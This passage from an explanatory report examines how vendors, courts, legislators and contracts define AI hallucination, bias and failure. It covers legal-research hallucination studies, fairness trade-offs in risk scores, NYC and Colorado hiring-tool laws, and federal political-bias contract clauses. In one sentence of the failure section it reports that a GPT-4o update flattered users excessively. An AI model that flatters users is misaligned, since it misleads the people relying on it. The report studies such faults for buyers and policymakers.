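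Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter much more when the event is this rare. If the true rate were exactly the advertised limit, a sample of 300,000 summaries would contain three severe hallucinations on average. A reviewer who wrongly labelled one harmless summary in 10,000 as severe would add about 30 more, so most of the severe hallucinations reported in the audit would be errors. If a reviewer missed half of the real ones, finding none in 300,000 would show only that the rate was below 2 in 100,000. A second reviewer would only partly solve this, because the two clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study often disagreed about what to flag.

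The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study found major hallucinations in 0.65% of GPT-4's sentences, 650 times the rate that Pieces advertised. This gap suggests that a hospital should have asked how Pieces arrived at its number, though it doesn't show that the company was wrong, because the systems, tasks and definitions differed.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Legal publishers made even bolder claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool, Lexis+ AI. Its main competitor, Thomson Reuters, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content in its legal database, Westlaw. Both companies' tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a database for relevant documents and then has an LLM write an answer based on them.

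In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and Yale, tested these claims with 202 questions: 80 on general legal research, 70 on particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 on simple facts and 22 with a false premise. They registered the questions publicly before the tests so that they could not later pick the ones the tools answered badly.

"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counts an answer as hallucinated if it is "incorrect or misgrounded". Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "No" is incorrect. "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, is correct but misgrounded, because that case is about police questioning. "Yes" with no citation counts as incomplete rather than hallucinated, as does a refusal to answer. An answer counts as accurate only if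 it is correct and cites valid, relevant authority.

The table shows the results for the three commercial tools. The last column excludes incomplete answers and gives the share of the rest that were hallucinated.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
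| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. So retrieval seems to have helped, but much less than the advertising implied. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer.

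The rate also tends to be higher for longer answers, since one false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If errors were spread evenly over the text, a 350-word answer from Lexis+ AI would contain a hallucination about 31% of the time, compared with 44% for Westlaw. By this rough calculation, length explains a little under half of the gap in the last column.

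Raters can apply the definition fairly consistently. A fourth rater, who had seen only the written criteria, relabelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77). That is better than the agreement between Bedi and colleagues' clinicians, even though judging whether a case supports a legal claim takes some expertise. The raters had three broad labels and a detailed guide.

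LexisNexis's claim could still be true under a narrower definition, in which a citation is "hallucination-free" if the case exists. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case in which another judge had written the opinion. That citation meets the narrower definition. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could also meet it by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

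### The publishers' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It compared Lexis+ AI, a general research tool, with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters' guides and templates for practising lawyers. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for general legal research, according to LawSites, a legal technology news site. The objection was reasonable. Ask Practical Law AI had failed to correct a false claim that Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, but the Westlaw tool answered correctly when a law firm's knowledge officer asked it the same question.

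Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. After the criticism, the company gave the researchers access, and they added the tool to the study within days. The Westlaw tool, which the company considered more suitable, had about twice the hallucination rate of the product it had complained about.

Thomson Reuters then disputed the new result in a reply on its own site, putting the tool's accuracy at about 90% "based on how our customers use it". In its internal tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the researchers had included types of question that its customers rarely or never ask.

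The two figures, 42% and 90%, may both be right for their own sets of questions. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose difficult questions and weren't trying to estimate the error rate in everyday use. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the publishers claimed, and a hard test is fair for that purpose. Typical questions would be more useful to a law firm deciding what to buy, but only the publishers know what those are. The researchers held back half of the dataset to serve as a fresh test, but they released their labels and the tools' answers, so outsiders can check much of their work, which they can't do with an unpublished internal test.

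Thomson Reuters also wanted benchmarks and definitions to be "established in partnership with those working in the industry". LexisNexis objected more mildly. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told LawSites that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. Working lawyers know which errors matter most, but the vendors had no agreed definition, even within one company. One Thomson Reuters executive used the word for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for plausible answers that were completely false. Magesh and colleagues add that vendor-led audits of facial recognition and hiring software have missed serious problems.

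Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said in an interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In context, he meant invented case names and statutes. A few months later, in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024), he proposed replacing "hallucination" with "errors" or "inaccuracies", because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication, and customers care just as much about real cases that don't answer the question. This brought him close to the researchers' position on what to count.

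They still disagreed about how much harm these errors do. Dahn considers a wrong citation in an otherwise correct answer low-risk, because a lawyer who reads the case will notice. Magesh and colleagues consider such citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer who only confirms that the case exists will miss the error. Who is right depends largely on how carefully lawyers check. Dahn accepts that even with an error rate of 1%, lawyers would have to check every answer, since they can't know in advance which ones are wrong.

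All these rates are for products from spring 2024. Both companies have since released new tools, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying the old numbers to them.

### What vendors promise in their terms

AI developers promise far less in their terms of service than these advertisements do. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users of ChatGPT, warn that output "may not always be accurate" and require users to check it before relying on or sharing it. They never mention hallucination. OpenAI provides the service "as is", with no warranty that it will be accurate or free of errors. It also limits its total liability, as far as the law allows, to $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater.

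Other developers have used similar language. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms warned that output could contain material inaccuracies even when it looked accurate because of its detail. Google's 2023 terms for generative AI told users not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice. Microsoft's October 2025 terms for its Copilot assistant went further and described it as for entertainment only. These developers do not need to define hallucination because they do not promise accuracy of any kind.

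Business customers get slightly more protection. In its *Business Terms*, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" to their documentation. Even if the documentation included a hallucination rate, a customer probably could not use this warranty to enforce it, because in the same terms OpenAI disclaims any promise that output will be accurate, "despite anything to the contrary".

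These terms can affect the hospital even if it never deals with a developer directly. If its vendor built the summary software on OpenAI's models under these terms, the vendor has promised the hospital a rate below 1% without any matching promise from OpenAI. An update to the model could put the vendor in breach, and the vendor would have to cover the cost itself. A small vendor may not be able to, so the hospital should ask how the vendor would pay.

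### Courts without a definition

Courts have decided cases about false AI output without settling what a hallucination is, because existing law lets them decide on other grounds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which broadly means carelessly giving false or misleading information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result.

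Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It also rejected a suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The result did not depend on whether the answer came from an LLM, an outdated script or a careless employee.

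A false statement does not always lead to liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT's answer to a journalist included a false claim that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The lawsuit did not mention Walters. He sued for defamation, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had received warnings from ChatGPT about its limits and had quickly established that the claim was false, so the court held that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken it as fact. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the claim had caused any loss the law could compensate.

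Both chatbots hallucinated under almost any of the researchers' definitions. Moffatt won because he had relied on the answer and lost money. In Walters's case, nobody who saw the statement believed it for long. The disclaimers helped OpenAI because they were evidence of how a reader would understand the output, not because they limited what OpenAI owes its customers. The result might have been different if a reader had seen no warning and repeated the story.

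Courts in China and Germany have also relied on general law. In a case that Chinese media called the country's first about AI hallucination, a user sued after a chatbot gave false information about a university and then offered compensation if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the chatbot's offer did not bind the company. It treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault. The court asked whether the company had taken reasonable care, for example by warning users and using suitable technical measures to reduce errors. It found that the company had, and ruled against the user.

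In Germany, the campaign group Campact objected to a claim by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, that Campact received public money. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, treating the false statement as the company's own. The result looks harsher than the one in *Walters* because the plaintiffs sought different remedies. Walters wanted damages, whereas Campact wanted an order to stop xAI from repeating the claim, which a German court can grant without finding fault.

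Lawyers who file false AI output face a stricter test, because they have a duty to check what they submit. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The cited cases were real, but some of the quotations were false. According to LLRX, the court distinguished these errors from "hallucinations" featuring fictitious cases, but held that the difference "does not absolve" the lawyer. Magesh and colleagues would have counted the false quotations as hallucinations. The choice of definition did not affect the outcome, because the lawyer had failed to verify the brief.

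### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a widely cited database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. He includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. Most entries concern invented citations, but he also includes false quotations and misrepresented authorities. *Farris* would therefore fit his criteria, even though the judges in that case used "hallucination" more narrowly.

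These criteria make the database easier to verify, since anyone can look up what the court found. They also exclude false citations that nobody noticed, that lawyers corrected before a ruling, or that a judge ignored. A rise in the number of cases could mean that lawyers are using AI more, that the tools are getting worse, or that judges are checking more carefully. An insurer could use the database to see what kinds of mistake lead to sanctions, but couldn't work out a hallucination rate without knowing how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI.

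### Legislators' alternatives

Legislators have also mostly avoided the word "hallucination", and the EU AI Act does not define it. The Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to have "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must state the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Much like the Pieces settlement, this combines a standard with a duty to disclose. The Act leaves the choice of metric largely open.

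Two New York bills from 2025 show how much the effect of a vague word depends on where it appears in a law. As introduced, Senate Bill 934 would have made operators of generative AI systems warn users that output may be inaccurate. Operators could comply without measuring inaccuracy, because every system would carry the warning. Senate Bill 5668, as introduced, would have stopped businesses from disclaiming liability when a chatbot gives a customer materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information that causes a loss. Under that bill, a court would have to decide whether a particular answer was incorrect and whether the error was material, much as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*.

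"Inaccurate" is easier for a court to apply than "hallucinated", because judges already decide whether statements are true. But it covers less than some of the researchers' definitions, which include statements that are accurate but unsupported by their source. The difference hardly matters to a customer suing over a wrong fare, but a doctor or lawyer who needs to trace each statement to its source would need a clause that requires support as well as accuracy.

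## Bias as group disparity and as political slant

Unlike hallucination, bias is the subject of several laws. The word has two main meanings in legal texts about AI. In anti-discrimination law, a biased system is usually one that disadvantages a group of people, for example by recommending fewer women for interviews. In US federal contracting since 2025, bias has also meant political slant in what a chatbot writes. A test for slant wouldn't show whether the same model ranks job applicants fairly, so a vendor's promise of an "unbiased" system can be true in one sense and false in the other.

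### Three definitions that conflict

Suppose the hospital buys a second tool, which flags patients who are likely to need emergency care within a month so that a nurse can phone them. The vendor promises that the tool is unbiased between two groups of patients, A and B. Statisticians could test that promise in at least three ways:

- Equal selection rates: the tool flags the same share of each group.
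- Equal error rates: the tool wrongly flags the same share of the patients who will stay well, and misses the same share of those who won't.
- Equal precision: the same share of the tool's flags are right in each group.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 500 patients in A and 200 in B will need emergency care. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the patients who will need it, and 80% of its flags are correct.

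| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Other patients flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |

The vendor can point out that the tool has equal precision in both groups and misses 20% of true cases in each. But a patient who will stay well is four times as likely to get an unnecessary call in group A as in group B, and the tool flags patients in group A two and a half times as often as those in group B.

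Removing one of these gaps opens another. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, the tool would have to flag another 120 patients who will stay well, and its precision in that group would fall to 50%. To flag half of group B, it would need 500 flags for 200 true cases, so at most 40% of the flags could be right. A more accurate tool would narrow the gap in false positive rates but not close it. If the tool found 95% of true cases and 95% of its flags were right, the rates would fall to 5% in group A and 1.25% in group B, and group A's would still be four times as high.

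Some algebra shows why. When 80% of flags are right, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones. In general, the number of wrong flags is the number of right ones times (1 − precision) ÷ precision. The number of right flags is the number of true cases times the share that the tool finds. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of people who are not true cases gives the formula that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses:

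false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who are true cases. Group A's false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and group B's is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

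### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict was behind a public argument about COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Among those who did, black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

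Both sides described the data correctly, but ProPublica tested for equal error rates and Northpointe tested for equal precision. Chouldechova reanalysed 6,150 of the defendants and found that 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended within two years. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, her formula implies that the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The real gap was larger, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended. Some critics said ProPublica's threshold for "high risk", a score above 4, was too low and suggested 7. Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates remained at 7.

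Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts every case perfectly. They also proved an approximate version of the result, so a developer can't avoid the problem by settling for near equality. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges.

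The theorems don't show which definition is best. Kleinberg and colleagues give a good reason to want calibration. If the same score meant a higher risk in one racial group than in another, a judge would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently by race. They also explain that equal error rates are appealing because people who don't reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher scores than people in another group who also don't reoffend.

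Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal prison sentences. Suppose high-risk defendants get 12 months in prison and the rest get 6. With the false positive rates in the hospital example, people who would not reoffend would serve 6 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.9 months longer on average in group A than in group B. False positives matter less when a flag leads to a phone call from a nurse, and the hospital should probably care more about missed cases.

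The data can also distort the comparison. Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism as future arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing, and tests of precision and error rates will both be inaccurate. A comparison of selection rates avoids this problem because it doesn't use outcomes, so it also can't show whether any of the flags were right.

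### What the laws ask for

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, measures bias by selection rates. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A hiring tool with the selection rates in the hospital example would have an impact ratio of 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40.

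Since 1978, US federal guidelines have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and still comply. Other laws determine whether a ratio shows discrimination.

An impact ratio is easy to calculate, but a small sample can make it nearly meaningless. If a tool selects three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. The result also depends on the choice of data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let an audit leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if the choice is public, and let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating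 bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list impact ratios and data reliability among the law's problems. They work for Eticas.ai, which built software to automate these audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a commercial interest in them.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's rules limit this to tools whose output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight is therefore outside the law, even if the score determines many of the outcomes.

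Colorado's 2024 AI Act was much broader, requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic such as race. A company could therefore be responsible for an unequal result it did not intend. The law exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

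Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law in April 2026, before it took effect. The company argued that "algorithmic discrimination", "reasonable care" and other terms were unconstitutionally vague, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The US Justice Department joined the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It objected to the law's diversity exception and said laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results".

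The department's argument has some merit. If base rates differ, equalizing selection rates will reduce precision, as in the hospital example. But Colorado's law required reasonable care, not equal selection rates. And where past discrimination produced the recorded base rates, an adjustment might make the results more accurate.

The court never decided whether the definition was too vague. It paused enforcement in late April at the request of both sides, according to HR Dive (2026), and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and "scraps all references to algorithmic discrimination", according to CFO Dive. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions and, according to DLA Piper (2026), relies on the state's existing anti-discrimination laws instead of a separate duty to prevent discrimination.

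EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the loss of that duty and of the requirement that companies run risk-management programmes. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive". Judges already know how to apply existing law, but it mostly applies after the harm is done, and a rejected applicant may never learn that a tool was involved.

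Texas went further in the other direction with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The Act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. An outsider can calculate an impact ratio from a list of outcomes, but the state would probably need internal messages, instructions or design documents to prove intent.

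The EU AI Act applies at an earlier stage, requiring providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take appropriate steps against these biases. The Act specifies no fairness measure. EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay its implementation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

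The table applies these laws to a hiring tool that selects 50% of one group and 20% of another.

| Law | What the disparity means for the company |
|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | It must publish the impact ratio of 0.40 |
| Colorado, 2024 act (repealed) | It might have to show that it took reasonable care |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Existing anti-discrimination law decides |
| Texas | No violation without proof of intent |
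| EU AI Act | The provider must show that it examined its data and acted on likely biases |

A vendor's promise that a tool is "free of unlawful bias" therefore means different things in Texas and in the European Union. The buyer could instead ask for a contract that specifies how bias will be measured, which groups will be compared, the minimum sample size and the largest acceptable gap between groups.

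### Whether anyone complied with Local Law 144

Local Law 144 has the most measurable definition of bias in the table, but it has produced few published measurements. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools.

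The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably had no such tool, and others may have had one but decided that it did not "substantially assist or replace" their discretion. Employers make that judgment themselves and need not publish it, so outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer is exempt or violating the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

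The city's regulator also had trouble telling which companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The regulator had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's team found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), though the true number might be lower.

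This is partly because the regulator struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Those are the employers a regulator most needs to find. The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Better inspections should help, but employers can still exempt themselves from the law by deciding how much weight to give a score. A similar law could require employers that rely on an exemption to say so publicly.

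### Political bias in federal contracts

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that it should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas"; the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

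The order's best evidence is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. A government has a reasonable interest in not paying for a tool that misstates history because of a hidden instruction. But critics can fairly say that the order's definition of neutrality is not neutral, because it singles out one side's programme as dogma.

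In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance that required vendors to provide documentation and disclosures and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then had to turn the principles into a contract clause. It published two drafts in 2026 before issuing the current text.

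| | March draft | June draft | Current clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Must be "neutral, nonpartisan", with DEI named as a dogma | The same, without naming DEI | No such requirement |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system is truthful | The contractor must ensure that the model is truthful | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
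| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and only after notice and a failure to fix the problem | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed the government to test a system with its own benchmarks without having to disclose them. A contractor could have failed a test it had never seen and then had to pay for the system's removal. The June draft improved on this by requiring the government to explain the basis for a finding of non-compliance.

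Contractors still objected to the definition. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) called the phrase "neutral, nonpartisan" subjective and untestable, and warned that contracting officers would enforce it inconsistently. It also pointed out that most contractors build on someone else's model, so a company could follow every configuration instruction and still be liable for a slant from the developer's training data. It said no available LLM could meet an absolute duty to be truthful, because all of them hallucinate. The coalition represents companies that would face this liability, but its point about testing is hard to dispute, since neither draft included a test.

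GSA dropped most of the disputed language in late September 2026. The current clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, so it applies to new contracts while formal rulemaking continues. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The government can still run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that "materially increases" output bias.

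According to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could label content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that even "objectivity" left officials some room to pressure vendors, though much less than before.

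"Bias" is now ambiguous within the clause as well. The executive order concerned political slant, but civil rights groups responded to the March draft "through a civil and human rights lens", as the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) puts it, and would presumably read "bias" as discrimination against groups. A contractor whose model update reduced one kind of bias might increase the other, and would have to guess whether to report the change.

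The executive order, like the Texas law, also forbids intentional bias, but an automated test of outputs can't detect intent. A model may lean one way because of its training text without anyone having wanted it to. A developer could therefore satisfy the order's definition and fail the government's test, or pass the test while hiding a deliberate slant on topics it leaves out.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure slant

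Two AI developers have published tests that could fill this gap. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic appears in five versions, with wording that ranges from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. Another OpenAI model grades each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: giving political opinions as its own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason.

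OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed more bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias.

That last figure has the same weakness as many hallucination rates, because its denominator is all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. An agency that wants a chatbot for policy research would need the rate among political answers.

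Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair sets the same task from opposing political perspectives, such as arguing for the Democratic approach to healthcare and arguing for the Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and well argued, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model being tested refused.

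| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic's models did not come first in its own test, which slightly eases the concern that the test favors them. The top four scores are too close for their order to mean much. All these models are from 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them, so the methods are now more useful than the scores.

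The companies define neutrality differently. OpenAI's test checks each answer on its own for objectivity, while Anthropic's checks whether the model treats the two sides alike. Suppose a model agrees with everyone, endorsing gun control when a supporter asks for the case for it and gun rights when an opponent asks. Anthropic's comparison would probably rate the pair as even-handed, but OpenAI's grader should mark both answers down for expressing an opinion. If a model instead wrote acceptable essays for both sides but consistently made the liberal one a little richer, each essay might pass OpenAI's test, and only a comparison would reveal the difference.

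Both approaches have difficulty with questions on which the evidence favours one side. A model that argues equally well that vaccines do and do not cause autism is symmetrical, but it would fall short of the "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" that GSA's clause requires. The test's designers have to decide which disputes deserve equal treatment, and partisans disagree about that too. Anthropic's pairs are also built around US politics, which has two main parties. Someone testing a model for Germany would have to choose which of its several parties to pair.

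User ratings are another possible standard for political slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On most questions, participants, including many Democrats, thought that nearly all the models leaned left. They saw less slant when the researchers told models to be neutral. An advantage of this standard is that vendors don't judge their own models. But it would penalise a model for stating an unpopular fact, and its results could shift with public opinion even if the model never changed.

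*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that complete neutrality is unattainable and that developers should aim for approximations. Both companies' tests can be defended as approximations. They give developers something concrete to improve, and Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun its test. Anthropic also checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two models agreed on 92% of the pairs. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. High agreement between models makes the result repeatable, but two models trained on much the same text could share a slant and both grade slanted answers as neutral.

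A contractor could cite either test as evidence of "reasonable efforts" under GSA's clause. The duty to report an increase in bias is harder to satisfy, because an update could improve a model's score on one test and worsen it on the other. The parties can avoid a dispute over this by specifying in the contract the test, the version of its questions, the grader and the size of change that counts as material.

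## Failure, malfunction and incident

Hallucination and bias are specific faults in an AI system's output. Insurers and legislators often prefer broader words such as failure, malfunction and incident, which can also cover faults that nobody has named yet. Engineers usually say a system has failed when it departs from its specification, the document that sets out what it should do. A lift specified to carry eight people has failed if it gets stuck between floors with six inside.

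A general-purpose model has no complete specification, because nobody can write down the right response to every request. Its developer may publish general principles and a buyer may add requirements, but these leave most cases open. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists unclear task definitions among the causes of incidents. Anyone can check whether a summary has the three sentences requested, but people will disagree about whether it is "concise".

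Developers sometimes recognise a behaviour as a failure only after it occurs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. No component had broken, and OpenAI had released the model it intended to release.

### Five words for things going wrong

The table separates five terms that contracts and laws often run together, using the hospital's summary software.

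| Term | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Error in output | A single result is wrong | One summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy |
| Malfunction | The system does not work as its maker intended | After an update, the software ignores everything past page 20 of a patient's notes |
| Defect | The product is less safe than people are entitled to expect | The vendor sells the software with no check for missing allergies |
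| Near miss | Harm was close but did not happen | A nurse notices the missing allergy before giving the drug |
| Incident | Harm happens | The patient receives penicillin and has a severe reaction |

Any of these can occur without most of the others. If the vendor promises an error rate below 1% and the true rate is 0.8%, the software meets its specification while making eight errors in every 1,000 sentences. One of those errors could kill a patient without any malfunction. A clause that covers only malfunctions might therefore exclude the ordinary mistakes of software that works as promised. By contrast, the page-20 fault is a malfunction even if every patient so far has had short notes.

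### Three definitions of an incident

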